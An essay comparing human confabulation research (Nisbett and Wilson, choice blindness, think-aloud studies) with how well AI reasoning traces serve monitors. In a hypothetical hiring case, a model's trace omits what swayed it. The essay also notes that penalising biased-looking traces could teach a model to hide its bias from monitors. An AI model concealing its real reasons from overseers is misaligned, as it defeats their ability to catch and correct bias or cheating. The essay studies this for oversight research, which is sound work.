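# Human confabulation and the use of AI reasoning traces for oversight

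## The question and the two arguments

Confabulation is giving a sincere but false account of one's own reasons. Psychologists have argued since Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's 1977 work that healthy people do it. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and software agents, do something that looks similar. Many write out their working before they answer, and the working often leaves out factors that changed the answer. AI developers still monitor this text, mostly with automated tools, to catch models that cheat or deceive. The findings about humans can be used to argue for or against this practice. Courts, employers and accident investigators learn a great deal from people who confabulate, which suggests that developers can learn from models too. On the other hand, a convincing account of a decision can be wrong even when nobody is lying, which is a reason to distrust a model's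 account as well.

### One decision, made twice

A company is choosing between two applicants for a payroll job, Ward and Price, who look almost equally qualified on paper. Ward's CV lists competitive sailing under "Interests". The hiring manager picks Ward and tells a colleague, sincerely, that the reason is Ward's experience running larger payrolls. But suppose the mention of sailing tipped the decision because it suggested a background like the manager's own, and that without it the manager would have picked Price.

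The company then gives the same two files to a language model. The model writes three paragraphs comparing the applicants, notes that Ward has run larger payrolls, and recommends Ward. It doesn't mention sailing, but when someone deletes the line about sailing and runs the model again, it recommends Price.

Those three paragraphs are a reasoning trace, the text a model writes before its answer or action, which researchers also call its chain of thought. The sailing line is a hidden influence, a factor that changes a decision and that an experimenter knows about, whether or not the decider mentions it. The manager confabulated. It is less clear whether the model did, because it is hard to say what sincerity would be in a model. It is safer to say that its trace omitted the influence and gave another reason.

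A monitor is a person or, usually, a second model that reads traces or actions and flags suspicious cases. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper with signatories from most of the leading AI companies, explains that the developer can then block the flagged response, replace it with a safer action, or look at the case more closely.

The verbalization rate is the share of cases in which the trace mentions a hidden influence, out of those where the influence changed the answer. Say the company runs a thousand pairs of files, one with a sailing line and one without. If the line changes 60 recommendations and the trace mentions sailing in 15 of those, the rate is 15/60, or 25%. The 940 unchanged recommendations are not counted. Counting the 60 takes some care because a model's output varies from run to run. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning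 to Be Monitored*, point out that an outcome that appears with a cue might have appeared without it, so some of Ward's wins may have nothing to do with sailing.

### Faithfulness and monitorability

Faithfulness is the degree to which a trace reflects the process that produced the answer. The hiring model's trace is not very faithful, since it attributes the result to payroll size when the result depended on a hobby. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) set a stricter standard in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, calling a trace faithful only if its steps are sound, the answer depends on them, and they disclose all the relevant causes.

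Monitorability is how well an observer can predict a stated property of a model's behaviour from what the observer can see, such as the trace. It therefore depends on which property is stated. Suppose the hiring model's trace again omits the sailing line, but includes a remark that the team wants someone young and that "overqualified" would be a good way to put this to Price. The trace is still a badly incomplete account of the decision. It would let a monitor catch age discrimination at once, but would provide no evidence of class bias.

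In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) give a more innocent example from OpenAI. A model doing long multiplication can use the fact that 2 × 2 = 4 without writing it down. Its trace is then not fully faithful, but a monitor that can also multiply 2 by 2 can still follow the working. They say monitoring can fail either because the trace lacks the relevant information or because the monitor cannot interpret it. OpenAI already monitors the traces of AI agents it deploys internally, and it cares about faithfulness only so far as it affects monitorability. Its researchers consider full faithfulness too strict a requirement and hard or impossible to measure.

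Even if a trace reports the model's computation accurately, a monitor may lack the expertise to judge it. For this reason Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, argue that evidence of faithfulness does not establish monitorability, or the reverse, and that a claim of monitorability holds only for a given class of monitors. They also distinguish the raw trace from the summary that a provider may release instead. A summary can omit the hedging and backtracking that a monitor needs, and can make the reasoning look more coherent than it was.

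### The argument from testimony

The case for relying on traces starts from how people already treat one another's accounts. Written out, it has three premises:

1. Models report what swayed them no less often than people do.
2. Institutions make productive use of people's reports, although those reports are often incomplete or wrong.
3. The conditions that make this possible for people's reports also hold for reasoning traces.

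Therefore, reasoning traces deserve about as much reliance as people's reports.

An informal version appeared on the forum LessWrong in 2024, in a post by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*. The post is a complaint about a mood among researchers, a general feeling that only a fool would trust a trace. Its central observation is that serious decisions depend on a great many factors, that people cannot list them all and are not even conscious of some, and that nobody expects them to. Why expect it of a model? The post ends by granting that traces leave things out and sometimes "lie", and adds that "SAEs and humans are like that too." (SAEs, or sparse autoencoders, are a tool for picking out meaningful patterns in a model's internal activity. Researchers go on using them despite comparable flaws.)

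The post also discusses what tests of faithfulness measure. Nobody knows how a model reached its answer, so experimenters test instead whether the answer depends on anything besides the trace. The post argues that an answer depending only on the trace is neither necessary nor sufficient for the trace to be honest. On an easy question, the model may settle on an answer before writing the trace, and the trace may then report that reasoning correctly even though the answer didn't depend on it. An answer could also depend entirely on the trace through a coded message that no reader can see.

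Some experimenters also edit a trace and check whether the answer follows the edit. To show what is odd about this test, nostalgebraist imagines a machine that takes control of a person's voice. It makes the person say that everyone in France speaks Italian, then begin the sentence "The language most commonly spoken in Paris is", and returns control for the final word. The test would score a person who says "French" as unfaithful, because that answer contradicts the forced words.

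The post does not compare rates or discuss institutions, so premises 1 and 2 go beyond it. Testing premise 1 requires measuring people and models under comparable influences. The premise is also easier to satisfy when people do worse. If managers almost never mention the sailing line, a model can match them easily, and the argument then depends mostly on premise 2.

Premise 2 is hard to deny, but it can be easily misread. An employment tribunal that hears the manager's story about payroll size does not have to believe it, and can check it against the manager's other hires, colleagues' accounts and the interview notes. "Comparable reliance" on the model's trace would mean weighing it alongside other evidence of that kind, which is much weaker than accepting it as the explanation.

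I would expect most of the trouble at premise 3.

 

A manager who lies to a tribunal knows they are risking their career. The tribunal's members also know roughly where to probe, because they have a lifetime's experience of how people think. Neither condition automatically holds when people question a model. In the forum post, nostalgebraist concedes part of this, expecting traces to become unfaithful when training pushes a model away from revealing its reasoning.

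Philosophers had a similar dispute before reasoning traces became common. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argued that critics hold automated decisions to an unrealistic standard because they overestimate how transparent human decisions are. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, does not contest the claim about human transparency but rejects the inference that a higher standard for AI is therefore unjustified. Hill argues that people tolerate opaque human judgment because its hidden processes evolved slowly, are much the same from person to person, and do not lead to outlandish choices. The hidden processes of AI systems change quickly and vary with their data and goals. In the hiring case, a tribunal knows to look for bias about class, age or looks, while a model might respond to something in the file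 that nobody would think to ask about. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, also defend a higher standard for algorithms in some situations.

Another reason not to rely on the 2019 argument in oversight is that Zerilli and colleagues are concerned with justification, the sort of reason a company owes Price. A monitor is looking for causes and intentions, and a reason that justifies choosing Ward may not help at all in finding out what produced that choice.

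### The argument from confabulation

The opposing argument begins with the same human failing:

1. People often give plausible and sincere accounts of their decisions that are false.
2. Models omit what swayed their answers and rationalise those answers in the same way.
3. If an account would look equally plausible whether or not it were true, its plausibility is no evidence that it is true.

Therefore, a plausible trace is no evidence of how the answer arose.

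Henning's *On Anthropomorphizing Token Traces* (2025) makes this point most directly. Henning writes that people often construct their introspective reports after the fact, and that models trained to produce traces do the same. They learn how to talk about reasoning, Henning says, which is different from learning to reason. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) draws the same parallel, noting that both kinds of account can be coherent and convincing without representing the process behind the decision.

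Barez and colleagues make the comparison more cautiously, in an appendix, and say they are not claiming that models think like people. Their main support for premise 2, which does not depend on the analogy, is that a language model computes along many pathways at once, while a trace is a single line of prose that can follow at most one of them and will tend to leave out others that mattered. They worry about what happens when engineers believe the trace. In one of their hypothetical cases, a self-driving car detects a cyclist, classifies the cyclist as a static sign, and produces a trace that reports no obstacles ahead, which leads the engineers to look for the wrong fault.

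Even so, their advice is milder than the conclusion above. They want researchers to stop treating traces as sufficient explanations without further checks, but to keep using them for communication. That seems right, because the full conclusion is stronger than the premises support. A trace is evidence about a possible cause if the trace is more or less probable when that cause was real than when it wasn't. The payroll story is about as likely to appear when sailing decided the matter as when payroll size did, so the company learns very little from it. A trace that mentions sailing as a point in Ward's favour is much more likely if sailing mattered, so the company learns a lot from it. Premises 1 and 2 establish that false accounts occur, but traces would be worthless as evidence only if their content never varied with the real cause.

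The two arguments can therefore both be partly right. The argument from confabulation is about faithfulness, and the argument from testimony is about usefulness, which is closer to monitorability. They conflict when someone treats a clean trace as an assurance. Suppose the company's auditor reads a thousand hiring traces, finds no mention of anyone's background, and signs off on the model as unbiased. Under the argument from testimony, this might be a reasonable use of imperfect reports, at least if other checks agree. Under the argument from confabulation, it is exactly the mistake to avoid. Korbak and colleagues, who favour monitoring, side with the argument from confabulation here. They say a benign trace is not strong evidence of safety when a model can do the task without writing out its reasoning.

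### Rejecting the comparison

A third view holds that human testimony is the wrong standard for judging traces, because traces have some advantages over it and one weakness that may be worse than any in a human witness.

One advantage is that a second model can read every trace the hiring model produces, whereas no company could question its managers about every decision. The other is that traces partly cause answers, whereas the manager's explanation came after the choice and cannot have produced it. Korbak and colleagues argue that in the Transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, any long enough chain of serial reasoning has to pass through the text the model writes. The trace then works as memory, and nostalgebraist makes the same point by calling it a bottleneck. This holds only for tasks hard enough to need such a chain. On easier tasks a model may still tend to write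 out its reasoning, but Korbak and colleagues do not consider that tendency robust. Picking between two CVs could well be an easy task in this sense, which would make the hiring model difficult to monitor.

The weakness comes from training, because developers reward and penalise models in ways that can change what their traces contain. This effect is known as optimization pressure. Penalising traces that look biased might teach the hiring model to omit the revealing remark about Price's age while still preferring younger applicants. An employer can also coach a manager to say the right things, but not through millions of trials that reshape how the manager speaks.

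Others reject the comparison because they trust people more. Alona Fyshe, who works in both computing science and psychology at the University of Alberta, argues in *Unreliable narrators* (2026), from the Canadian AI institute Amii, that when people think out loud their words match their thoughts "in most circumstances", but that language models' words do not. Fyshe concludes that developers should not use traces to ensure safety, or even rely on them for debugging. But people think aloud during a task, and the manager gave an explanation afterwards, so one can accept Fyshe's trust in people who think aloud and still believe that managers confabulate. Fyshe's practical conclusion is harder to accept. Fyshe infers that traces are useless because they are unfaithful, but the remark about Price's age shows how a trace can be unfaithful and still useful.

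In its coverage of Subbarao Kambhampati's lab, Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes the more radical doubt that the meaning of the words in a trace may be incidental to whatever reasoning took place. If that were true in general, it would make little sense to ask whether a trace is an honest account of the reasoning.

The word "testimony" is open to objection. Philosophers usually define testimony as requiring an intention to communicate, and *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* (2026), a master's thesis in social epistemology, notes that present AI systems probably have no such intentions. But the argument from testimony does not depend on the word, because an investigator can learn from rough notes that their writer never meant to show anyone. The lack of an audience may even help. The manager chose words with a colleague listening, whereas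 developers who reward only the final answer put no direct pressure on the trace to look good. Korbak and colleagues expect that such a trace could contain intentions that the answer would hide.

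## What confabulation experiments show about people

The hiring manager in the example is invented, so the case can't show how often real people miss what influenced their decisions. To measure that, an experimenter has to know the cause of a decision better than the person who made it. Experimenters usually change one detail for some subjects but not others, then compare the two groups' choices. Much of the debate still centers on *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977), which reviewed decades of such work and added several small new studies.

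### Causes that people leave out

In 1931 the psychologist Norman Maier hung two cords from a laboratory ceiling, too far apart for anyone holding one to reach the other, and asked people to tie the ends together. Several solutions were easy, but the hard one was to tie a weight to one cord, set it swinging, and catch it while holding the other. When a subject had been stuck for some minutes, Maier casually set a cord in motion while walking past. Subjects typically found the solution within 45 seconds. When Maier asked how they had thought of it, one answered "It just dawned on me", and a psychology professor described an image of monkeys swinging from trees. Under persistent questioning, slightly less than a third of the subjects mentioned the moving cord.

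Even that figure may be too high. Maier showed some subjects a useless clue, a weight twirling on a cord, before showing them the moving cord. All of them said the useless clue had helped and denied that the moving cord had played any part.

In another study that Nisbett and Wilson describe, Nisbett and Stanley Schachter gave people a placebo pill before a series of electric shocks and told them it would cause palpitations and trembling. These people tolerated four times as much current as people who could blame their symptoms only on the shocks. When the experimenter asked 12 of them why, only 3 said they had attributed their symptoms to the pill. A typical answer was that the subject had built radios at 13 or 14 and had perhaps got used to electric shocks.

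In one of their own studies, Nisbett and Wilson had 81 students memorise pairs of words, some chosen to prompt particular answers later. Students who had learned "ocean-moon" were more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such pairs, the share of target answers doubled from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave one as the reason for an answer. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mothers used it, or that they liked the box.

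When the experimenters asked directly whether the word pairs might have had an effect, about a third of the students said yes. Nisbett and Wilson checked these answers with an "awareness ratio", which is close to the verbalization rate. It divides the number of students who reported an influence by the number who were probably influenced. They estimated the second number by subtracting the number of target answers students gave without the planted pair from the number they gave with it. The ratio ranged from 0 for some target words to 244% for others. At 244%, about 24 students reported an influence for every 10 who were probably influenced, so the direct question produced many false reports.

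The same subtraction also implies that about half of the students who gave a target answer after learning the planted pair would have given it anyway. For them, "my mother uses it" may have been a true explanation.

The best-known study began when Nisbett and Wilson tried to influence shoppers by changing the smell of clothes and noticed that the order of the clothes mattered instead. In one version, 378 passers-by judged which of four different nightgowns was of the best quality. In the other, 52 people judged four identical pairs of nylon stockings. People favoured whatever lay furthest to the right, and they chose the right-most stockings almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewer suggested it, virtually everyone denied it.

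People also made the opposite error and said they were influenced by things that had no effect. Students read a harrowing passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, with or without a description of a baby's messy crib. Of those who read the description, 86% said it had increased the emotional impact, but students who read the passage without it reported the same impact. In a study of reactions to a film, 55% of viewers who had heard a power saw outside the room said wrongly that the noise had lowered their ratings. Most viewers who saw the film badly focused said correctly that the focus had made no difference.

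None of these figures estimates how often people are mistaken in ordinary life. Nisbett and Wilson say they picked situations in which they expected people to be mistaken. They also say they were bad at picking them and about as poor as their subjects at guessing the causes, since most of the details they expected to matter had no effect and many that they expected to have no effect mattered.

### The outside observer

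If people cannot observe what caused their choices, how do they explain them so fluently? Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people rely on general theories about what usually causes what. For example, someone who says a party was fun because of the guests may have just asked themselves why people enjoy parties, and then checked that none of their enemies were there.

If people have a private view of their own decisions, they should explain those decisions better than someone who has only read a description of the situation. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows ran the fullest test of this idea. Women read a long file on an applicant for a counselling job at a crisis centre. The experimenters varied five details: whether the file described the applicant as attractive, whether it gave her an excellent academic record, whether it said she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, whether it said she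 had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers rated the applicant on four qualities and said how much each detail had affected each rating. Observers who never saw the file answered general questions, such as how much an attractive appearance would affect their liking for someone.

The table gives the results as correlations, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

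| Quality rated | Readers' reports and the actual effects | Readers' reports and observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| Sympathy towards clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |

The readers knew what had affected their ratings of intelligence, but the observers guessed it just as accurately, presumably because it is common knowledge that academic success makes a person look clever. For the other three qualities, the readers' reports bore almost no relation to what had affected their ratings, yet still agreed closely with the observers' guesses.

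The agreement on wrong answers is stronger evidence of a shared source than equal accuracy is. Two people can both be right about the weather when one has looked out of the window and the other has read a forecast, but shared mistakes are much harder to explain unless they used the same source. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that a correct report should count as evidence of self-awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's guess. The manager's explanation that Ward had payroll experience does not meet that standard, because a stranger could have guessed it from the job advertisement.

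But each correlation in the table compares average answers about only five details, which is very little data. Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller reanalysed the study in 1978, judged the statistical tests inappropriate, and found evidence that readers did have some access to their own reasoning. In *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, Adair and Spinner (1981) argued that the comparison with observers is confounded. They also argued that the data do not support the study's conclusions once demand characteristics are considered. These are cues in an experiment from which people can infer the answer the experimenter expects. Apologising for a noisy power saw and then asking whether the noise mattered is a fair example.

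### What Nisbett and Wilson claimed

Their thesis is narrower than its reputation suggests. It concerns retrospective explanations, which people give after a decision, and specifically reports of how some particular thing affected a judgment or choice. They claimed that people often get these reports wrong and may answer by judging what would be a plausible cause, without consulting any memory of the process. They added that even correct reports come from theories that happen to fit the case. This last claim goes furthest beyond their evidence, because a study in which people answer correctly can rarely show how they reached the answer.

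Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people have a good deal of self-knowledge. A person knows what they are paying attention to and sensing, and knows their own emotions, evaluations and plans better than any observer does. Nisbett and Wilson call this knowledge of content, as distinct from knowledge of process. The professor's image of monkeys is an example of content. It was probably real and may even have helped, but it was not the process that produced the solution.

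They also expected accurate reports whenever the real cause is noticeable and plausible and there are few other plausible causes. Someone who has just been punched by a stranger can correctly say why they dislike the stranger. Admissions officers and car mechanics should know roughly how they weigh the evidence, because other people taught them the rules. They conceded that their studies could not show that people can never report a process accurately. To show that, an experimenter would have to interrupt people mid-decision, warn them to watch their own thinking, and coach them in how to do it.

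In the payroll example, the research gives a strong reason to doubt that a manager who was swayed by a line about sailing knows that it influenced the decision, because that influence is part of the process of thought. A plan to reject older applicants is content, and the research gives no reason to doubt that a manager who has such a plan knows about it.

### Reasons for choices nobody made

All of these studies show that a group was influenced, but they can't show whether the planted words led any particular student to say "Tide". In 2006 Hall, Johansson and colleagues complained in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* that no experimental programme was continuing the work of Nisbett and Wilson's article, even though it was perhaps the most cited in the recent history of consciousness studies. Hall and Johansson's group had just started such a programme.

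In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face they found more attractive. The experimenter then laid the photographs face down, slid the chosen one across the table, and on some rounds asked why the person had chosen it. Each person saw 15 pairs, and on three of them the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

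After excluding two participants who saw through a fumbled trick, the team had 354 switched rounds. Participants noticed the switch immediately in 46 of them, or 13%. Adding everyone who showed some sign in a later interview of having noticed brought the total to no more than 26%. The similarity of the two faces made no difference. Unlimited time to choose helped somewhat, but even with unlimited time and dissimilar faces, participants caught no more than 27% of the switches immediately. The team named the effect choice blindness. Of the participants who had noticed nothing, 84% said they would have spotted such a switch if someone had tried it on them.

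When explaining their choice, some people cited features found only in the face they had been handed, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde. Others described the face they had actually chosen, for example by praising the smile of a woman who looked solemn in the photograph they were holding. Raters who did not know which rounds involved a switch scored the explanations for emotion, detail and certainty. Their scores showed no difference between explanations of real choices and explanations of choices the speaker had never made.

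Johansson told the British Psychological Society's Research Digest that interviews afterwards had ruled out the possibility that participants noticed something had gone wrong but were too polite to tell the researcher. The team also got similar results with a computer in place of the card trick. Participants detected 19% of switches between abstract patterns, and 32% and 37% in two versions with faces. *Choice Blindness in Financial Decision Making* (McLaughlin and Somerville, 2013) applied the method to investment and pension choices, and *The neurocognitive basis of confabulatory introspection* (Vogel, 2024) used it to study the brain.

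Choice blindness gives the best evidence that healthy people produce false reasons that sound just like true ones. It is weaker evidence about hidden influences, because the photos are swapped after the participant chooses, so the swap cannot have affected the choice. A participant who describes what is nice about the wrong face has lost track of which face they chose, which is a different failure from not knowing what caused the choice. Johansson and colleagues suggest that explanations of ordinary choices may also be mostly confabulated. Their data are consistent with this but do not support it, since true and false explanations could sound alike whether false ones are common or rare.

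In one neurological case, a patient explained his own choice even though he could not have known its real cause. Surgeons have treated severe epilepsy by cutting the main bundle of nerves between the two halves of the brain, after which each half sees things that the other does not. In the 1970s Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed one such patient two pictures at once, a chicken claw to the left half, which controlled his speech, and a snowy scene to the right half. He then picked out related pictures, a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left. When they asked why, he said that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. He gave this explanation without hesitation, although the half of his brain that controlled speech had never seen the snow. A few surgical patients cannot show how often people with intact brains do the same.

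### Whether the questions were fair

Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon, who went on to develop the theory behind think-aloud reports, objected in 1980 to the timing and wording of Nisbett and Wilson's questions. They held that people can report what they are attending to while it is still in short-term memory. A general "why?" after the event may concern something the person never attended to or has already forgotten, and someone who cannot retrieve an answer will infer one. On this view, Nisbett and Wilson had shown how people respond to poorly timed and worded questions. This is a good reason not to extend their findings to every kind of report. It is a weaker defence of retrospective explanations, because employers, tribunals and colleagues routinely ask "why?" after the event.

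In *Unconscious influences on decision making* (2014), Newell and Shanks found little convincing evidence of unconscious influence in most of the decision research they reviewed. They argued that a test of awareness should be free of social pressure, ask about the information that actually drove the choice, take place during the decision or immediately after it, and give people the same cues they had when they chose.

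Newell and Shanks argue that the stocking study fails the second requirement. Shoppers usually look at items one at a time from left to right. If the stockings are identical and a shopper follows the rule "prefer this pair if it is no worse than the last one", the shopper will always choose the right-most pair. Such a shopper is comparing quality throughout, and is correct to say so. Position matters only because it sets the order of the comparisons. Newell and Shanks compare the shopper to someone who views flats from Monday to Thursday and takes Thursday's. Nobody would say that the day of the week had unconsciously influenced that person. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical re-examination of the stocking study, similarly argues that sceptics have confused the causes of a decision process with the process itself.

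This is a good defence of the shoppers' sincerity, and perhaps of their self-knowledge. How much it matters depends on why someone is asking. A shop that wants to know why the right-hand stockings sell best won't find out from customers who talk about quality, however accurately they describe their own comparisons. Similarly, if the sailing line made the payroll manager read Ward's file more warmly, and so made Ward's experience look stronger, then "experience" is an honest description of the last step. But it leaves out the sailing line, and an auditor needs to find what would have changed the outcome.

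Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, tested whether better questioning would help. They repeated the choice blindness experiment with 30 people. On two of the three switched rounds, they asked for reasons, as the Swedish team had. On the other, they left the photograph face down and interviewed the participant for 17 to 45 minutes before turning it over. The interviewer led participants back to the moment of choosing and, without ever asking "why?", asked what they had looked at first, what happened next, and how they knew they had decided.

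After an ordinary question, participants detected 16 of 48 switches (33%), close to the 27.5% the Swedish team found in a repeat of its own experiment in 2006. After the long interview, they detected 20 of 25 (80%). They reported only 8 of those 20 as soon as they saw the photograph. They reported the rest in the closing interview, some only after the experimenter had explained the trick.

Two problems make it hard to read this as evidence that people can find their real reasons with help. First, the interviewer knew which photographs were switched. Petitmengin and colleagues considered using an interviewer who did not know but decided against it, partly to stay close to the original procedure, and they cite the transcripts as evidence that the interviewer never hinted at what the chosen face looked like. The second problem seems to me more serious. Someone who spends half an hour recalling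 a face will remember it better, and will therefore notice when a different one turns up. Detecting the switch measures memory for what was chosen and leaves open whether the much longer explanations, which averaged 2,900 words against 208, were any more accurate about the causes of the choice.

### Weighing attributes that everyone can see

In another line of research, people make many decisions from the same list of facts. The experimenter uses statistics to estimate how much weight each fact carried, then compares these weights with the ones people report. Early studies found poor agreement between the two. Newell and Shanks cite a 1972 study of 13 stockbrokers choosing stocks, in which the correlation between stated and calculated weights was only 0.34.

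They suspect that the method was partly responsible, since people typically stated their weights just once, after a long run of judgments. Recognition tests gave better results. In one, family doctors had decided whether to prescribe drugs such as cholesterol treatments for 130 hypothetical patients. Ten months later, each doctor saw 12 bar charts of calculated weights, one of them their own, and picked the three that looked most like their own practice. Their own chart was among the three 48% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

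The largest recent study of this kind is much more favourable to people. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (2025), Morris, Carlson and colleagues had participants make 100 choices between pairs of homes to rent. Each home had nine listed attributes, including size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Participants then rated how much each attribute had influenced their choices. In another version, participants chose between real films and had to watch the trailer of one they had picked.

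A computer model estimated the weights from the choices. It also allowed for shortcuts, such as choosing based on a single attribute. Earlier researchers had assumed that everyone adds up all the attributes, but only 40% of these participants did. Some of the apparent lack of self-knowledge in older studies may therefore have come from fitting the wrong model.

The average correlation between a person's stated and estimated weights was 0.80 in one study of homes, 0.86 in a second, and 0.57 for films. Around half of the participants in the studies of homes relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but the averages without these participants were still 0.75 and 0.82. People were worse at describing how they had combined the attributes. Between 35% and 47% identified the right combination of shortcuts, compared with about 17% expected by chance.

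Morris and colleagues also ran a stricter version of the observer test. Nisbett and Wilson's observers had only a bare description, but these observers saw every choice a particular person had made and earned more money the more accurately they worked out that person's weights. They still did worse than the people who had made the choices, with average correlations of about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people only apply general theories to themselves, or only infer their reasons from their own behavior. People could still hold private theories about their own tastes, although observers demographically similar to the person choosing did no better than others.

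The results surprised specialists. The team described the study of homes to 147 decision scientists, whose average prediction for the correlation was 0.44. Only three predicted a figure as high as 0.80. Senior faculty gave the lowest predictions, averaging 0.32.

Participants' accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and nothing the team measured explained much of the difference. People who described themselves as insightful were no more accurate than others, so a confident manager is no more reliable on this point than a hesitant one.

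### Why there is no single human rate

The 2025 results do not overturn those of 1977, because participants in the newer study never had to think of a cause unprompted. All nine attributes were in plain view, and the questions afterwards named each one. Participants also knew from the start that they should pay attention to how they were choosing. If they had also tended to choose whichever home appeared on the right of the screen, the questionnaire would not have covered it, and the stocking study suggests that very few would have volunteered it.

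The two kinds of study therefore measure performance on different tasks. In one kind, people were questioned after being affected by something subtle that they had no reason to suspect. Nobody mentioned the influence in the stocking study, a quarter did in the placebo study, and just under a third did in Maier's. In the other kind, people deliberately weighed known attributes, and they could usually say which ones had mattered most. Averaging these results would be meaningless, because the average would depend mainly on which influences the experimenters chose to test.

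The payroll manager probably falls into both groups. The manager might answer fairly accurately if asked how much payroll experience counted compared with formal qualifications, but would probably never mention sailing if asked an open question about why Ward got the job. The first premise of the argument from testimony is that models report what swayed them at least as often as people do. Anyone making that argument has to specify which of these two kinds of answer the premise refers to.

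## Which kind of human report a reasoning trace resembles

Everyone in the confabulation experiments explained a choice after making it. A model writes its reasoning trace before it answers, and the answer may depend on what it wrote. It makes sense to check which kind of human report a trace most resembles before applying the human findings to traces.

Suppose the hiring manager leaves three records of the choice between Ward and Price. The first is a think-aloud report: while reading the files, the manager says whatever comes to mind into a recorder, without trying to explain it. The second is a set of working notes, where the manager adds up payroll figures on paper because the sums are too long to do mentally. The third is a retrospective explanation, which the manager gives the next day when telling a colleague why Ward got the job.

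| Record | When the person produces it | Does the decision depend on it? | Who it is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrospective explanation | After deciding | No | A listener |
| Think-aloud report | While deciding | Hardly: the person would think much the same in silence | Nobody in particular |
| Working notes | While deciding | Yes | The writer |

Nisbett and Wilson's studies and the choice blindness experiments tested explanations that people gave afterwards. They are direct evidence about the conversation with the colleague, but only indirect evidence about the recording and the sheet. Some psychologists even treat thinking aloud as a remedy for confabulation. *Tell Us What You Really Think* (2023), a study of how people answer trick questions, lists it among the problems that think-aloud methods overcome.

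### What people can report while thinking

The standard account of think-aloud reports comes from *Verbal Reports as Data* (Ericsson and Simon, 1980), the article in which they criticised Nisbett and Wilson's questions. It builds on their point that people can report what is still in short-term memory. Someone multiplying 17 by 45 in their head holds the carried 3 and then the first product, 315, and can say each one aloud. But someone adding 3 and 4 remembers that the answer is 7, so they have no steps to report.

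Ericsson and Simon distinguished three levels of verbalization. At Level 1, people say words that are already in their minds. At Level 2, they put something non-verbal into words, such as an image. At Level 3, they do extra work to speak, for example by inferring a reason for what they just did. The theory predicts that Level 1 does not change the course of thinking and that Level 2 may slow it down. Level 3 can change it, because people must produce thoughts they would not otherwise have had.

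Early experiments fitted these predictions. In 1973, Karpf had 40 people solve puzzles aloud and 20 others solve them in silence. The two groups solved about as many puzzles, though the talkers took roughly 50% longer. But when Gagné and Smith had some people give a reason for every move in a 1962 study of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle that involves moving disks between pegs, those people found shorter solutions than the others and later did better on a harder version.

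Fox, Ericsson and Best, in *Do Procedures for Verbal Reporting of Thinking Have to Be Reactive?* (2011), pooled 94 studies, with nearly 3,500 participants, that compared people who spoke while working with people who did the same task silently. The correlation between thinking aloud and performance was −0.03, statistically indistinguishable from zero, but describing or explaining one's thoughts raised performance. All the procedures tended to slow people down. The average may hide some variation, since *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition*, a 2019 review, cites evidence that the effect of thinking aloud depends on the task.

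This meta-analysis is good evidence that thinking aloud does not disturb thinking, but it does not establish that the reports are true. People could perform normally while saying things that had little to do with how they solved the problem. To test accuracy, researchers have to compare what people say with what they do. Ericsson and Simon cite an experiment by Dulany and O'Connell in which people stated a rule and then sorted a card. On all but 11 of 34,408 trials, they put the card where they had said they would.

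The accuracy of think-aloud reports depends on people voicing their thoughts without explaining them. Ericsson and Simon (1998), in *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life*, recommend warming people up with a multiplication such as 24 × 36, which produces fragments like "carry the 2" and "one forty four". People thinking aloud rarely correct themselves or finish their sentences. When they explain their thinking to someone else, they check that they are making sense and shift towards more orderly methods that are easier to describe.

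By this standard, a trace that wanders and backtracks looks more like thinking aloud than the hiring model's three tidy paragraphs do. But style is weak evidence, because a language model learns from many kinds of human writing and can produce fragments as easily as paragraphs. Ericsson and Simon's theory also rests on facts about human memory, and nobody has shown that a model writes down whatever it is "attending to" in a comparable sense.

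### What people leave out while thinking aloud

Ericsson and Simon never claimed that these reports were complete. With practice, a skill stops leaving intermediate results in short-term memory, so a novice can report steps that an expert cannot. People also tend to stop talking when a task gets hard. Ericsson and Simon quote the psychologist Karl Duncker's remark that a record of someone thinking aloud is fairly reliable "only for what it positively contains".

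Reading involves many steps that people cannot report. In *Using think-aloud methods to investigate inter- and intra-individual differences in reading processes*, van den Broek (2026) explains that a text automatically activates related ideas in a reader's memory, without effort or awareness. Thinking aloud mainly captures what readers do deliberately. If the manager stopped to think "a sailor, how nice", the recording would probably include it, but it would probably miss any warmth towards Ward that the word "sailing" triggered automatically.

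Maier's two-cord experiment supports the same conclusion. In a seldom-cited result that Ericsson and Simon highlight, subjects who described the solution as arriving in a single step did not remember the moving cord, but everyone who described more than one step mentioned it. Whether subjects reported the hint seems to have depended on how they reached the solution, and an average across all of them hides this.

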